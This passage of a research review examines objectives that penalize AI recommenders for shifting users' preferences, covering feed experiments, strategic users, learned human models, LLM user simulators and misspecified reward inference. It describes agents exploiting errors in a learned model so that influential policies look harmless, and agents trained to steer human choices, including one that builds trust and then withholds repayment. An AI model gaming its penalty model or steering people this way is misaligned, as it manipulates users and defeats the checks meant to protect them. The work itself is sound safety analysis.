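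| Opinions never respond to the feed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinions follow the current feed | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Opinions shift and then stay | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Opinions follow the current feed, but only in people who had chosen the chronological one | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured effect | 0.12 | 0.02 | Not tested |

Turning the algorithm on rules out the first model, and turning it off rules out the second. The last two are both still possible because the researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The asymmetry remained when they reweighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education. But they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it. A designer who uses the chronological feed to return people to their natural preferences needs to know which of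 the two remaining models is right, and the last column describes a trial that could distinguish them.

The test is also weaker when the trial is less precise. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, one model could predict a change of 0.5 degrees and another a change of 4, and both predictions would fall inside the confidence interval. A penalty proportional to the predicted change would be eight times as large under the second model. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many people. A platform could find them among its own users, but Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough participants for sessions of about 23 minutes. They suspect that effects too small for them to detect may always be difficult to identify under controlled conditions.

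### What a successful prediction leaves unchecked

Suppose two models both predict that a feed will make people 2 degrees colder towards the other party after a week, and a trial confirms it. In the first model the effect then levels off, and in the second it grows by 2 degrees every week. After ten weeks, the first predicts a total of 2 degrees and the second predicts 20. A system that plans over months would rely on predictions that the trial didn't test. Liu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out radicalization over months or years.

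These experiments also don't check forecasts for individual users. A large trial can estimate average effects for groups defined in advance, but a personalized penalty requires the effect on each user. Researchers sometimes estimate individual effects by switching a person back and forth between two conditions. This works only if the effect of one condition wears off before the next begins, and the X experiment suggests that a feed's effect may not wear off.

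Some policies are too harmful to test. Liu and colleagues avoided white nationalism, support for ISIS and vaccine scepticism as topics because of the ethical implications. An objective against manipulation has to deter such policies, so it needs forecasts of effects that nobody should test in a trial. Testing a milder version helps only if the effects scale up predictably. If ten conspiracy videos a month don't change Bob but a hundred convert him, a trial with ten would wrongly suggest that a hundred are safe.

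A survey may also fail to capture the preferences that the objective needs. A rating of warmth towards a party doesn't measure how much better or worse an outcome is for the person, and people can answer differently because they have learned something. Almost 90% of participants in the fourth YouTube-style experiment said the videos had taught them something new. If Bob supports a higher minimum wage after learning how far wages have fallen behind prices, his survey answers may change by as much as if he had come to care more about low-paid workers. A penalty based on those answers would be the same in both cases.

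### Users who train the feed

Surveys take up users' time, so a company might prefer to check its forecasts against clicks. But people can change how they click without changing what they like. Bob may enjoy a conspiracy video and still skip it because he expects one click to fill his feed with similar ones.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) distinguish naive users, who do whatever is best for them at the moment, from strategic users, who also consider how their behaviour will affect later recommendations. The usual choice model assumes that users are naive. Suppose a conspiracy video is worth 1 more to Bob than a cookery video, but he thinks that choosing it will make his later recommendations worth 2 less to him. Under the exponential rule with β = 1, he would choose the conspiracy video 73% of the time if he were naive, but because he is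 strategic he chooses it 27% of the time.

Now suppose the platform moves him to random recommendations and tells him that his clicks no longer affect them. He starts choosing conspiracy videos 73% of the time. Under a model that treats him as naive, the random feed appears to have raised the relative value of these videos by 2, although his tastes are the same. If random recommendations are the baseline, an objective that penalizes preference shifts will penalize the ordinary feed for one that never happened. Randomization doesn't correct this error, because the change of feed did cause the change in clicks.

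Cen and colleagues tested for strategic behaviour with their own music player. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, although songs were selected the same way for both groups.

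The researchers also told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. This suggests that they gave up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants described similar behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it.

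One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people rate songs to shape their own recommendations, the message about likes should have a larger effect on people who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. Some participants may have followed what sounded like an instruction. The researchers argue that this can't explain everything, because people who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that nobody had mentioned. Either way, the ratings depended on what people believed about the algorithm, so it would be wrong to model them as a direct sign of taste.

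A company may not notice that strategic behaviour is a problem while it keeps the same algorithm. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows mathematically that such behaviour can even help a platform whose interests are close enough to the user's, because it provides cues that the platform would otherwise miss. It does harm when the platform uses the same data to predict behaviour under a different algorithm, as it must to forecast a baseline. Switching to a signal that users don't know about, such as how fast they scroll, works only until they find out and change their scrolling too.

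The paper proposes designing algorithms that give users no reason to behave strategically, for example by offering a choice of several algorithms or better ways to give feedback. For a trial, a company could instead ask users to make some choices that it promises not to use for recommendations. This would give a cleaner measure of what users like, if they believe the promise.

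## Training an agent against a learned model of people

A trial on real people can test one policy, but an agent may go through thousands of policies during training. A developer can avoid experimenting on people at that scale by training the agent on a learned model of them. If the model contains errors, the agent can find policies that look harmless only because the model underestimates their influence. A more accurate model reduces this risk, but an agent with a bad objective can also use it to work out how to manipulate people more effectively.

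### Searching for low predicted influence

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 policies, each of which would shift people's preferences by 1.0. Its model predicts each shift with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 0.3. The predictions are right on average, so a developer who checked a few policies at random would probably find nothing wrong.

But the agent picks the policy with the lowest prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest prediction averages about 1.0 − 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. A penalty based on that prediction is a quarter of what it should be, even though the search hasn't reduced the agent's influence.

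The more policies an agent searches, the less accurate the prediction becomes for the policy it chooses. The lowest predicted influence averages 0.54 among 10 policies, 0.25 among 100 and 0.03 among 1,000. An agent that searched widely enough would nearly always find a policy with almost no predicted influence, even if every policy had the same true effect.

Searching does help if some policies are safer than others. Suppose the true shifts also vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The policy with the lowest prediction then causes a true shift of about 0.47 on average, less than half the typical shift. But the model predicts almost no shift for it, so the developer would still greatly overestimate its safety.

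Unfamiliar policies make the problem worse because a model's errors are usually larger in situations that its training data don't cover. Suppose 90 of the 100 policies resemble ones in the logs, and the errors for the other ten have a standard deviation of 0.6. If all the true shifts are again 1.0, the lowest prediction averages 0.26 among the 90 familiar policies and 0.08 among the ten unfamiliar ones. The agent will choose an unfamiliar policy about two times in three, although these make up only a tenth of the options and are no safer than the rest.

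In practice, errors are correlated. Two feeds that differ by a single video will have almost the same error, so 100 similar feeds give the agent only a few separate chances to find a large underestimate. But reinforcement learning compares far more than 100 policies and keeps adjusting the agent towards whatever scores better.

A penalty-based objective usually also rewards the agent for engagement. If influencing people raises engagement, the highest-scoring policies will tend to influence people a lot while the model predicts little influence. Carroll and colleagues' recommender simulation is consistent with this, since the learned model overrated an unpenalized recommender more when that recommender had trained inside the model.

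### Steering people with a model of their choices

The opposite danger needs a model that is right about people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents to steer people's choices without letting them practise on a single person. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to the choices people made in a task under ordinary conditions.
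2. Freeze the network and train an agent by reinforcement learning to run the task in a way that pushes the network's choices towards a chosen goal.
3. Let the trained agent run the task for new people.

In the first task, people repeatedly choose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face shows whether the choice earned a reward. The agent has to make them prefer one square, the target. Before each choice, it decides whether each square carries a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it can't simply give the target more.

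The network learned from 484 people's choices. Against this network, the agent got the target chosen 76.4% of the time. With 157 new people, it achieved 70%, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The agent therefore kept about three quarters of its advantage over 50% when it moved from the model to people.

In simulations, the agent began by rewarding the target square often, until the simulated person had settled on it. It then used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them. If the person tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, the agent placed the other square's reward on the turn just after the attempt.

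These tactics depended on an accurate model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another agent to exploit Q-learning, a learning algorithm that psychologists use as a rough model of human learning. Q-learners chose that agent's target about 73% of the time, but the network fitted to people chose it only 58.1% of the time. When the agent trained on that network faced a Q-learner, the Q-learner chose its target only 55.2% of the time.

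The second task tested attention over 350 trials. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The agent could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about how a person was responding. The 139 people who saw the agent's order averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The agent had spread the rare symbols across the task but placed more of them near the end, when people were more likely to slip.

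In the third task, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with the agent. The researchers tripled the investment, and the agent decided how much to pay back. An agent trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from people than an agent that made random repayments. Another agent, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, significantly narrowed the gap between them. Both agents did slightly worse with people than with the model, possibly because the researchers fitted the model to one group of people and tested the agents on another.

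The networks fitted to people in these experiments were tiny. They had ten units for the task with two squares, eight for the attention test and three for the investment game, according to Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement. Commercial platforms have far more data and much larger models, but their users also have more freedom than someone choosing between two squares.

These experiments changed what people did during a short task, but they don't show that anyone's preferences changed. They do show that steering people requires less knowledge than protecting them. The network predicted choices without separating what people wanted from the mistakes they made. A designer needs that separation to compute a penalty on preference change, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer it. An agent that only has to produce a certain behaviour doesn't need it, so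 the agent could harm people using a model that is too poor to measure the harm.

### Why it matters which facts about people a system learns

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that whether learning more about people helps a system serve them depends on what it learns. Their example is a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a reward if the user watches it to the end.

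Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes the video is

e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the tricks that work on this user. The value of watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², with zero for spending the time on something else. Tricks therefore raise the chance of watching but add nothing to the value.

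Suppose one video matches the user's preferences well but uses the wrong tricks (Δ_R² = 0.05, Δ_p² = 0.7). The user has a 47% chance of finishing it and would gain 5. Another video matches the preferences less well but uses the right tricks (Δ_R² = 0.15, Δ_p² = 0.05). The user has an 82% chance of finishing it and would lose 5. A recommender that maximizes completed views will choose the second video.

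Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users. The users finished 77% of the videos from a recommender that had information about both their preferences and their irrationalities, and the average value to the user was about −2.4. They finished 46% of the videos from a recommender that always picked the video closest to the user's preferences, and the average value was about +3.

Gorman and Armstrong also compared two recommenders that maximized views, one that initially knew only users' preferences and one that initially knew only their irrationalities. Both were equally good at getting people to watch, but the first initially chose videos that suited users better, while the second exploited their irrationalities from the start. They conclude that knowing people's irrationalities makes a system more dangerous than knowing their values does, and that systems should learn values directly instead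 of learning biases first and working out values from behaviour.

In the simulation, the first part of this conclusion holds only for a while. Both recommenders kept learning from what users watched, and their choices moved towards those of the fully informed recommender. Withholding information about users' irrationalities delayed the harm but didn't prevent it, because the objective still rewarded views. The result also depends partly on the assumption that tricks have no value to the user, which few people who enjoy cliffhangers would accept.

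The advice to learn values directly is also hard to follow, since a designer can't infer values from behaviour alone. A penalty on preference change is even harder to reconcile with this advice, because it requires a model of which experiences change people and by how much, which a manipulator would also want to know.

Gorman and Armstrong add that the danger may be greatest during development. Designers will probably add their assumptions about human values step by step and correct them as they see what the system does. Until they finish, the system has an incomplete objective but may already predict people well.

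### Language models as stand-ins for users

Developers now often use language models to simulate the people an AI system will serve. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) does this to test a way of personalizing a chatbot. The method compares the chatbot's internal activity during its first answer with its activity after the user has asked for changes. It averages the difference over many conversations with the same user, then adds that average to the chatbot's activity when the chatbot answers new questions.

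The 40 users in the main test were language models, each with a real person's public LinkedIn profile as its instructions. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the same profile and judged which answers the person would prefer. For one chatbot, the best version of the method raised the average Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, from 1364 to 1605. That gap corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

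Wang and colleagues also found that adjustments made for one simulated user worked less well for another, so the method picked up something specific to each user. But the profiles list jobs and education and don't include how people like their questions answered. The language models had to fill in those preferences, and no human took part in the evaluation to check them. Wang and colleagues warn that users may prefer flattery or unjustified confidence, and that a system shouldn't always give them what they prefer.

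The case for such simulations rests largely on how well language models reproduce single answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes an earlier study that built "digital twins" of over 1,000 people from interviews. The twins reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

Simulated users do less well when they have to behave like people throughout a conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The best model scored 76.0 on a 0–100 index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The customer-service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

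Simulated customers were easier to deal with than people because they were more polite, gave more information upfront and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. An agent trained only on such users would get little practice with resistance. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small test, instructing one model to behave more like the people in the study lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

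### Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

The customer-service study tested behaviour and ratings, but an objective against manipulation depends on how people change. A few recent studies do compare changes in opinion or belief.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded the private opinions of 2,788 people before and after they discussed a controversial topic in groups of four. Seven language models then played the same people, starting from their real opinions. The simulated groups moved much closer to agreement than the human groups did.

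In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people. Each person had rated how much they believed a political statement, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to change their own. The models changed their ratings more than people did, and 11 of the 12 followed the group more closely. A model's change was only weakly correlated with the change in the person it represented. The descriptions were fairly sparse, so richer ones might make the models more accurate.

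A third comparison tests how well models predict whether a particular argument will persuade a particular person. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They selected pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked eight language models to judge each reply separately. Error rates ranged from 41% for GPT-5.5, the best model, to 46%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

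The models' estimates of how persuadable people are also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to answer as the author of the post, its error rates imply that it judged about 80% of replies persuasive. When they asked it to predict the author's reaction as an outsider, the figure was about 20%. In fact, 50% of the replies were persuasive. A penalty proportional to predicted influence would be four times as large with the first instruction as with the second.

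Errors that apply to only some kinds of argument are more dangerous, because an agent can exploit them. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of the people who received them, but the models predicted 24% on average. An agent penalized for the influence these models predict would therefore have a reason to prefer emotional appeals. The 42% figure is rough, since only about 60 replies were purely emotional.

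Simulated people can also change their attitudes too little. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a task in which the digital twins failed to change their attitudes. More extreme attitudes were associated with less change in people but more change in twins. A designer therefore can't correct the models by assuming that real people are always harder to influence.

All four studies concern people's stated opinions and beliefs. None measured whether months of using an AI system changed what people want, which a preference-dynamics model would have to predict. Their results give reason to doubt a language model's predictions of such changes, even over short periods.

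### Ensembles, familiar policies and fresh data

One defence against errors is to combine the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble. In the example with 100 equally influential policies, averaging five models with independent errors raises the lowest prediction from 0.25 to 0.66. The true shift is still 1.0, so the penalty is about two thirds of what it should be.

The improvement is smaller if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance of each model's errors comes from a component all the models share. Averaging five models then raises the lowest prediction only to 0.42, and no number of models can raise it above 0.47. Language models probably share many errors, since Chen and colleagues found that they agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Zhou and colleagues accept that a result is less likely to depend on one model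 if several simulators agree on it, but say that this agreement can't replace a check with humans.

Choosing models that differ in useful ways may help more than adding similar ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and took first steps towards closing it by pairing simulators with complementary behaviour. A designer could also apply a simple worst-case penalty by using an ensemble's highest prediction instead of its average.

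Another defence penalises the agent for adopting a policy unlike those in the training data. Dezfouli and colleagues mention several proposed remedies for errors outside the training data but didn't build any into their own agents. They relied on small networks, which they hoped would extrapolate more safely.

Keeping to familiar policies removes only some of the error. In the earlier example, an agent that could choose only from the 90 familiar policies would still find one with a predicted shift of about 0.26. The restriction can also exclude good policies. If a platform's logs come almost entirely from feeds that maximize engagement, a feed designed not to change people's tastes will be unfamiliar, and the agent will be penalized for adopting it.

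The most direct way to correct the model is to collect new human data. The designer tests the agent's chosen policy on people, adds the results to the training data, refits the model and trains the agent again. In the example with 100 policies, the first test would show that a policy with a predicted shift of 0.25 causes a shift of 1.0. If the test corrected only that policy's prediction, the agent would switch to the policy with the next-lowest prediction, about 0.36. After ten such tests, the lowest remaining prediction would still average only 0.63, and ten groups of people would have undergone a shift that the objective was supposed to prevent.

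In practice, testing one policy also improves predictions for similar ones, so progress should be faster. Chuang and colleagues found that training language models on real discussions made simulated groups converge less, including on new topics and with new groups of people. But the simulated participants still changed their opinions differently from the people they represented.

None of these defences deals with the danger of an accurate model. Dezfouli and colleagues propose the cycle of testing and retraining as a way for experimenters to get whatever behaviour they want from people, and conjecture that it will often succeed. A company that repeatedly corrected its model to make a penalty more accurate would also be improving a tool for steering its users.

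Removing the agent's access to the model after training wouldn't solve this. The agent in the attention test had no access to the model during the task but still caused extra errors, because training had already produced an effective order. The designer would have to keep the model away from any agent whose objective rewards influence. That is difficult with a penalty-based objective, because the agent has to train on the model's predictions while it is also rewarded for any engagement its influence produces.

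## Small errors in the model of the person, and penalties built to withstand them

Every model of people will be somewhat wrong, even if no agent has searched it for weaknesses. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences, each improvement in the model makes an objective against manipulation safer, but if a tiny error can reverse the result, even a nearly correct model may not prevent manipulation.

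Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that both can happen. They consider a system that watches a person act, assumes a model of how the person chooses, and infers the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable under that model. The model's error is how far its predictions are from the person's true behavior. A reward function is specified by numbers called parameters, and the inference error is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

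### A nearly perfect model that infers the opposite

The negative result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the position of a steering wheel. For any choice model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person whose behaviour the model predicts almost perfectly in every situation, but whose preferences it infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

An example from the paper's appendix can be adapted to Bob. Suppose he sets a slider anywhere from 0, for only cookery videos, to 1, for only conspiracy videos. Under the exponential rule that the model assumes, a setting of 1 is evidence that he loves conspiracy videos. The real Bob follows the same rule with one exception. If he loves cookery, he is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose a setting within half a trillionth of 1. He still does so only about 3 times in 10,000, so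 the model's predictions are almost always right. But if the only recorded choice is a setting of exactly 1, the model infers that he loves conspiracy videos, when the correct inference is that he loves cookery.

Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the construction puts the person's quirk exactly at the recorded action, and someone who likes a setting of 1 will usually like 0.99 as well.

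### When the error stays in proportion

Their positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Making chocolate more rewarding, for example, should never turn someone who already prefers it towards vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the predicted actions

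The constant c measures the curvature of each action's log-probability with respect to the parameter. The average covers only the situations the person gets into, so mistakes about situations that never arise don't affect it.

The assumption can fail even in simple settings. In one of the paper's examples, a person on a 3 × 3 grid does best by going up if a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing the person go up therefore leaves two separate ranges of possible preferences.

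Even where the assumption holds, the bound may be loose. Take the exponential rule with two videos and β = 1, and let the parameter be the difference in their values. If the strongest preference the model allows makes a person choose one video 73% of the time, 2/c is about 10. If it makes them choose that video 99% of the time, 2/c is about 200. The guarantee is therefore weak for a model that has to cover people with strong preferences, such as a converted Bob.

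Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for mistakes about how much people care about the future and about what they expect their actions to cause. In both cases, the error in predicted actions is at most proportional to the mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. If a person has five possible actions, the largest reward is 3, and the model assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.97, the bound on the prediction error is 500. By the same measure, predicting that Bob picks a video 27% of the time when he picks it 73% of the time is an error of only 0.46.

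In their simulations, the inferred reward was much less sensitive to errors in the model of the person than these bounds suggest. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated their 30% chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and the system had to infer how much they valued reaching a goal. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, it had to infer where the landing pad was from players who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In both settings, small errors in predicting people's actions were accompanied by small errors in the inferred reward.

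The researchers then collected landings from ten real people and trained a network to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers blended the imitation into a model of a near-optimal player. The more of the imitation they blended in, the more accurate the inferred position of the pad became.

This is encouraging, but the test is easier than a designer's real task. The blended model moves straight towards the right answer, whereas a designer who doesn't know that answer may improve a model in one respect and make it worse in another. The system also had to infer only one number, and the "person" was a network that imitated ten people at once. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its assumption fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

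### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors leave the important conclusions unchanged. They count an inferred reward function as correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one or, less strictly, if the same policies are best under both. The table gives their results for a system that assumes the exponential rule and applies it to each action's total value, including later consequences.

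| Mistake about the person | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How consistently choices follow values (β) | The ranking of policies is still right |
| The choice rule, where the best actions are still the likeliest and every action is possible | The best policies are still right, but the ranking of others may be wrong |
| How much weight the person gives the future | No guarantee |
| What the person's actions lead to | No guarantee |

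A wrong β is harmless here because it only multiplies all the inferred values by the same number. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that small mistakes by the person carry over to the inferred reward without growing, provided a reward function close to the true one explains the behaviour. By contrast, Skalse and Abate show that a system that assumes people always choose the best action isn't robust to any misspecification.

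A wrong discount factor is harmful because positive and negative rewards at different times can cancel out. Suppose a video series gives Bob a reward of −9,000 now and 10,000 at the next step, and his discount factor is 0.9. The two cancel, so he is indifferent to the series, just as he would be if both rewards were zero. A system that assumes his discount factor is 0.91 could infer from his indifference that the rewards are −9,100 and 10,000. Under Bob's real discount factor, those rewards add up to −100, although he doesn't mind the series. With larger rewards, the same small mistake could produce an error of any size.

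Errors in predicting the results of actions have a similar effect. If a video is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 1,000 or one worth −1,000, its expected value is 0. If the system estimates a 51% chance of the good outcome, it calculates an expected value of 20.

The 2022 paper left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that it may not. They use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. With any error in the assumed discount factor or transition rule, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

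The apparent conflict with Hong and colleagues' bound, which grows in proportion to the error in the discount factor, comes from the different reward functions each paper allows. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments the reward function has only one unknown number. These restrictions rule out a hidden cost of 9,000 and a hidden benefit of 10,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function. They also object that squared distance is a poor measure of error, since two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

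Their own measure has a drawback too, because it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose Bob chooses conspiracy videos 50.1% of the time, and a slightly wrong model predicts 49.9% for the same preferences. This error can reverse the preference inferred for him, and the measure counts that reversal as the largest possible error even though he hardly cares which video he gets. Their analysis is also worst-case, so one badly misjudged reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee.

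Ordinary mistakes about a person's foresight can also matter. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person walks towards a reward at the bottom of a grid because he doesn't look far enough ahead to see the one at the top. A system that assumes he is noisily rational concludes that the top reward can't be much larger. In that paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

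### What carries over when preferences change

These results all concern people with fixed preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people also assumed that the way these people behave doesn't change over time.

The negative results still apply when preferences can change, because fixed preferences are a special case. A method that can't guarantee a good estimate for people with fixed preferences can't guarantee one for everyone. If anything, changing preferences are harder to estimate, since the system has fewer choices to learn each set of preferences from.

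The positive results don't carry over so easily to penalties. A penalty depends on the difference between two estimates, so if each can be off by 0.2, the difference can be off by 0.4. An error that affects both estimates equally cancels out, but influence may also change how a person makes decisions, and then even a mistake about β is no longer harmless. Suppose a conspiracy video is always worth 1 more to Bob than a cookery video, but long sessions tire him and lower his β from 2 to 1. The share of the time he chooses conspiracy videos falls from 88% to 73%. Under a model that keeps β at 2, his preference appears to have halved, so the penalty counts a change in preference that didn't happen.

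The results about what actions lead to are perhaps the most relevant. Someone who plans ahead chooses partly by what his choices will lead to, which may include changes in his own preferences. If we treat his preferences as part of the state of the world and R(a; θ) as a single fixed function of that state, the model of how his preferences change becomes part of the transition rule, where any error removes the guarantee. The real problem is even harder, because the theorem assumes the observer can see the state, and a person's preferences are hidden. If Bob never plans ahead, an error about how his preferences will change doesn't distort what his choices reveal about his present ones, but it still makes the forecast wrong.

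### How a wrong forecast distorts a penalty

Under a penalty, errors in the forecast lead to wrong decisions in different ways. Each score in the table is the benefit minus twice the preference shift, and doing nothing scores 0.

| Policy and error | Benefit | True shift | Correct score | Shift according to the model | Score according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy feed, influence underestimated | 10 | 8 | −6 | 3 | 4 |
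| Language course, influence overestimated | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Feed that follows a teenager's interests, wrong baseline | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Feed that keeps her watching cartoons, wrong baseline | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 5 |

The system shows the conspiracy feed and withholds the language course. For the teenager, the model uses her present preferences as the baseline, although she would have outgrown cartoons without the system. The penalty therefore falls on the feed that lets her outgrow them, and the system favors the one that keeps her interested in them.

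A developer can also discover underestimates of a policy's influence more easily than overestimates. The system may deploy a policy after underestimating its influence, and a follow-up survey could then reveal the change in people. But it never uses a policy if it overestimates the influence, so it collects no data that could correct the mistake. A developer who learns only from deployed policies will therefore tend to correct the underestimates and keep the overestimates, making the system too cautious over time.

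The designer can use more data to correct a bad forecast of how the teenager would have developed, but not to decide whether her natural development is the right baseline. If she had been drifting towards an eating disorder, for instance, few people would want to penalize a feed for changing her course.

### Judging a policy by several models

A designer who doesn't trust one model can use several. Suppose three models all assign a benefit of 10 to policy P and 7 to policy Q. They differ on how much P influences the person, predicting shifts of 1, 1 and 10, but all predict a shift of 3 for Q. The penalty weight is again 2. A fourth model, which the designer may include, predicts shifts of 10 for P and 4 for Q.

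| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of 1 to 3 | Worst of 1 to 3 | Model 4 | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 8 | −10 | 2 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first three models, averaging selects P, because two favourable forecasts outweigh a terrible one. A worst-case rule scores each policy by its least favourable model, so it selects Q. Adding Model 4 makes the worst-case rule select doing nothing, because Model 4's prediction for Q is only 1 unit higher than the others, but that is enough to make Q's score negative.

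Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper contains an extreme version of this caution, a criterion that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person might have. Kanwal and Tran observe in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that this criterion would probably often recommend inaction in real situations. Protecting against more possibilities leaves a designer with fewer acceptable policies.

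One way to soften the worst-case rule is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available under the same model. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) considers both this rule and the worst-case rule for recommendations to people whose preferences are uncertain, and reports a common belief that minimizing the largest regret is less conservative. That is true here, where the largest regret across all four models is 11 for P, 7 for Q and 8 for doing nothing, so this rule selects Q.

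Oddly, though, the regret rule selects Q partly because P is available. Doing nothing has a regret of 8 only because it passes up P, which scores highly under the first two models. Without P, Q and doing nothing would tie with a regret of 1 each. The rule weighs missed benefits as heavily as harm, so an attractive but possibly manipulative policy can change how the system ranks two other policies.

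A tail-risk penalty lies between the average and the worst case. The designer gives each model a probability and scores a policy by its average over the worst part of that distribution, such as the worst 10%. If only the first three models are in use and model 3 has a probability of 2%, the worst 10% for P consists of 2% at −10 and 8% at 8. The average is 4.4, so P still beats Q. At a probability of 5%, the average is −1 and Q wins. Q starts to win at about 4%, compared with 39% under ordinary averaging. Under the worst-case rule, Q wins however improbable model 3 is.

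This gives far-fetched models less influence, but someone has to defend the probabilities it requires. A designer might find it hard to say whether a model of lasting radicalization deserves a probability of 2% or 5%, and here the choice decides the outcome.

Recommender researchers already use related methods for uncertain ratings. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (2026) chooses the items that would get the highest expected ratings under the least favourable distribution in a set built around estimated averages and correlations. This protects a user from items that the system wrongly expects her to like, but not from items that change what she likes, because the ratings in the method don't depend on what the system shows her. To use it against manipulation, a designer would have to build a similar set of possible preference changes, for which there is much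 less data than for ratings.

### Caps on influence

Another design replaces the penalty with a limit. Kanwal and Tran propose several constraints on how a system may change people, including one they call bounded influence. At each step t, it measures the induced preference shift by comparing expected preferences:

Δₜ = distance(expected θₜ under the policy, expected θₜ under the baseline)

The sum of Δₜ over all steps must stay within an influence budget B, and no single Δₜ may exceed a maximum, δ.

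A cap, unlike a penalty, can't be outweighed by a large benefit. If P's benefit were 100 instead of 10, its worst score with a penalty weight of 2 would be 80, and the worst-case rule would select it. A cap of 5 on the shift predicted by any model would still exclude it. A cap therefore suits kinds of influence that no benefit should justify, and it removes the need to choose a penalty weight.

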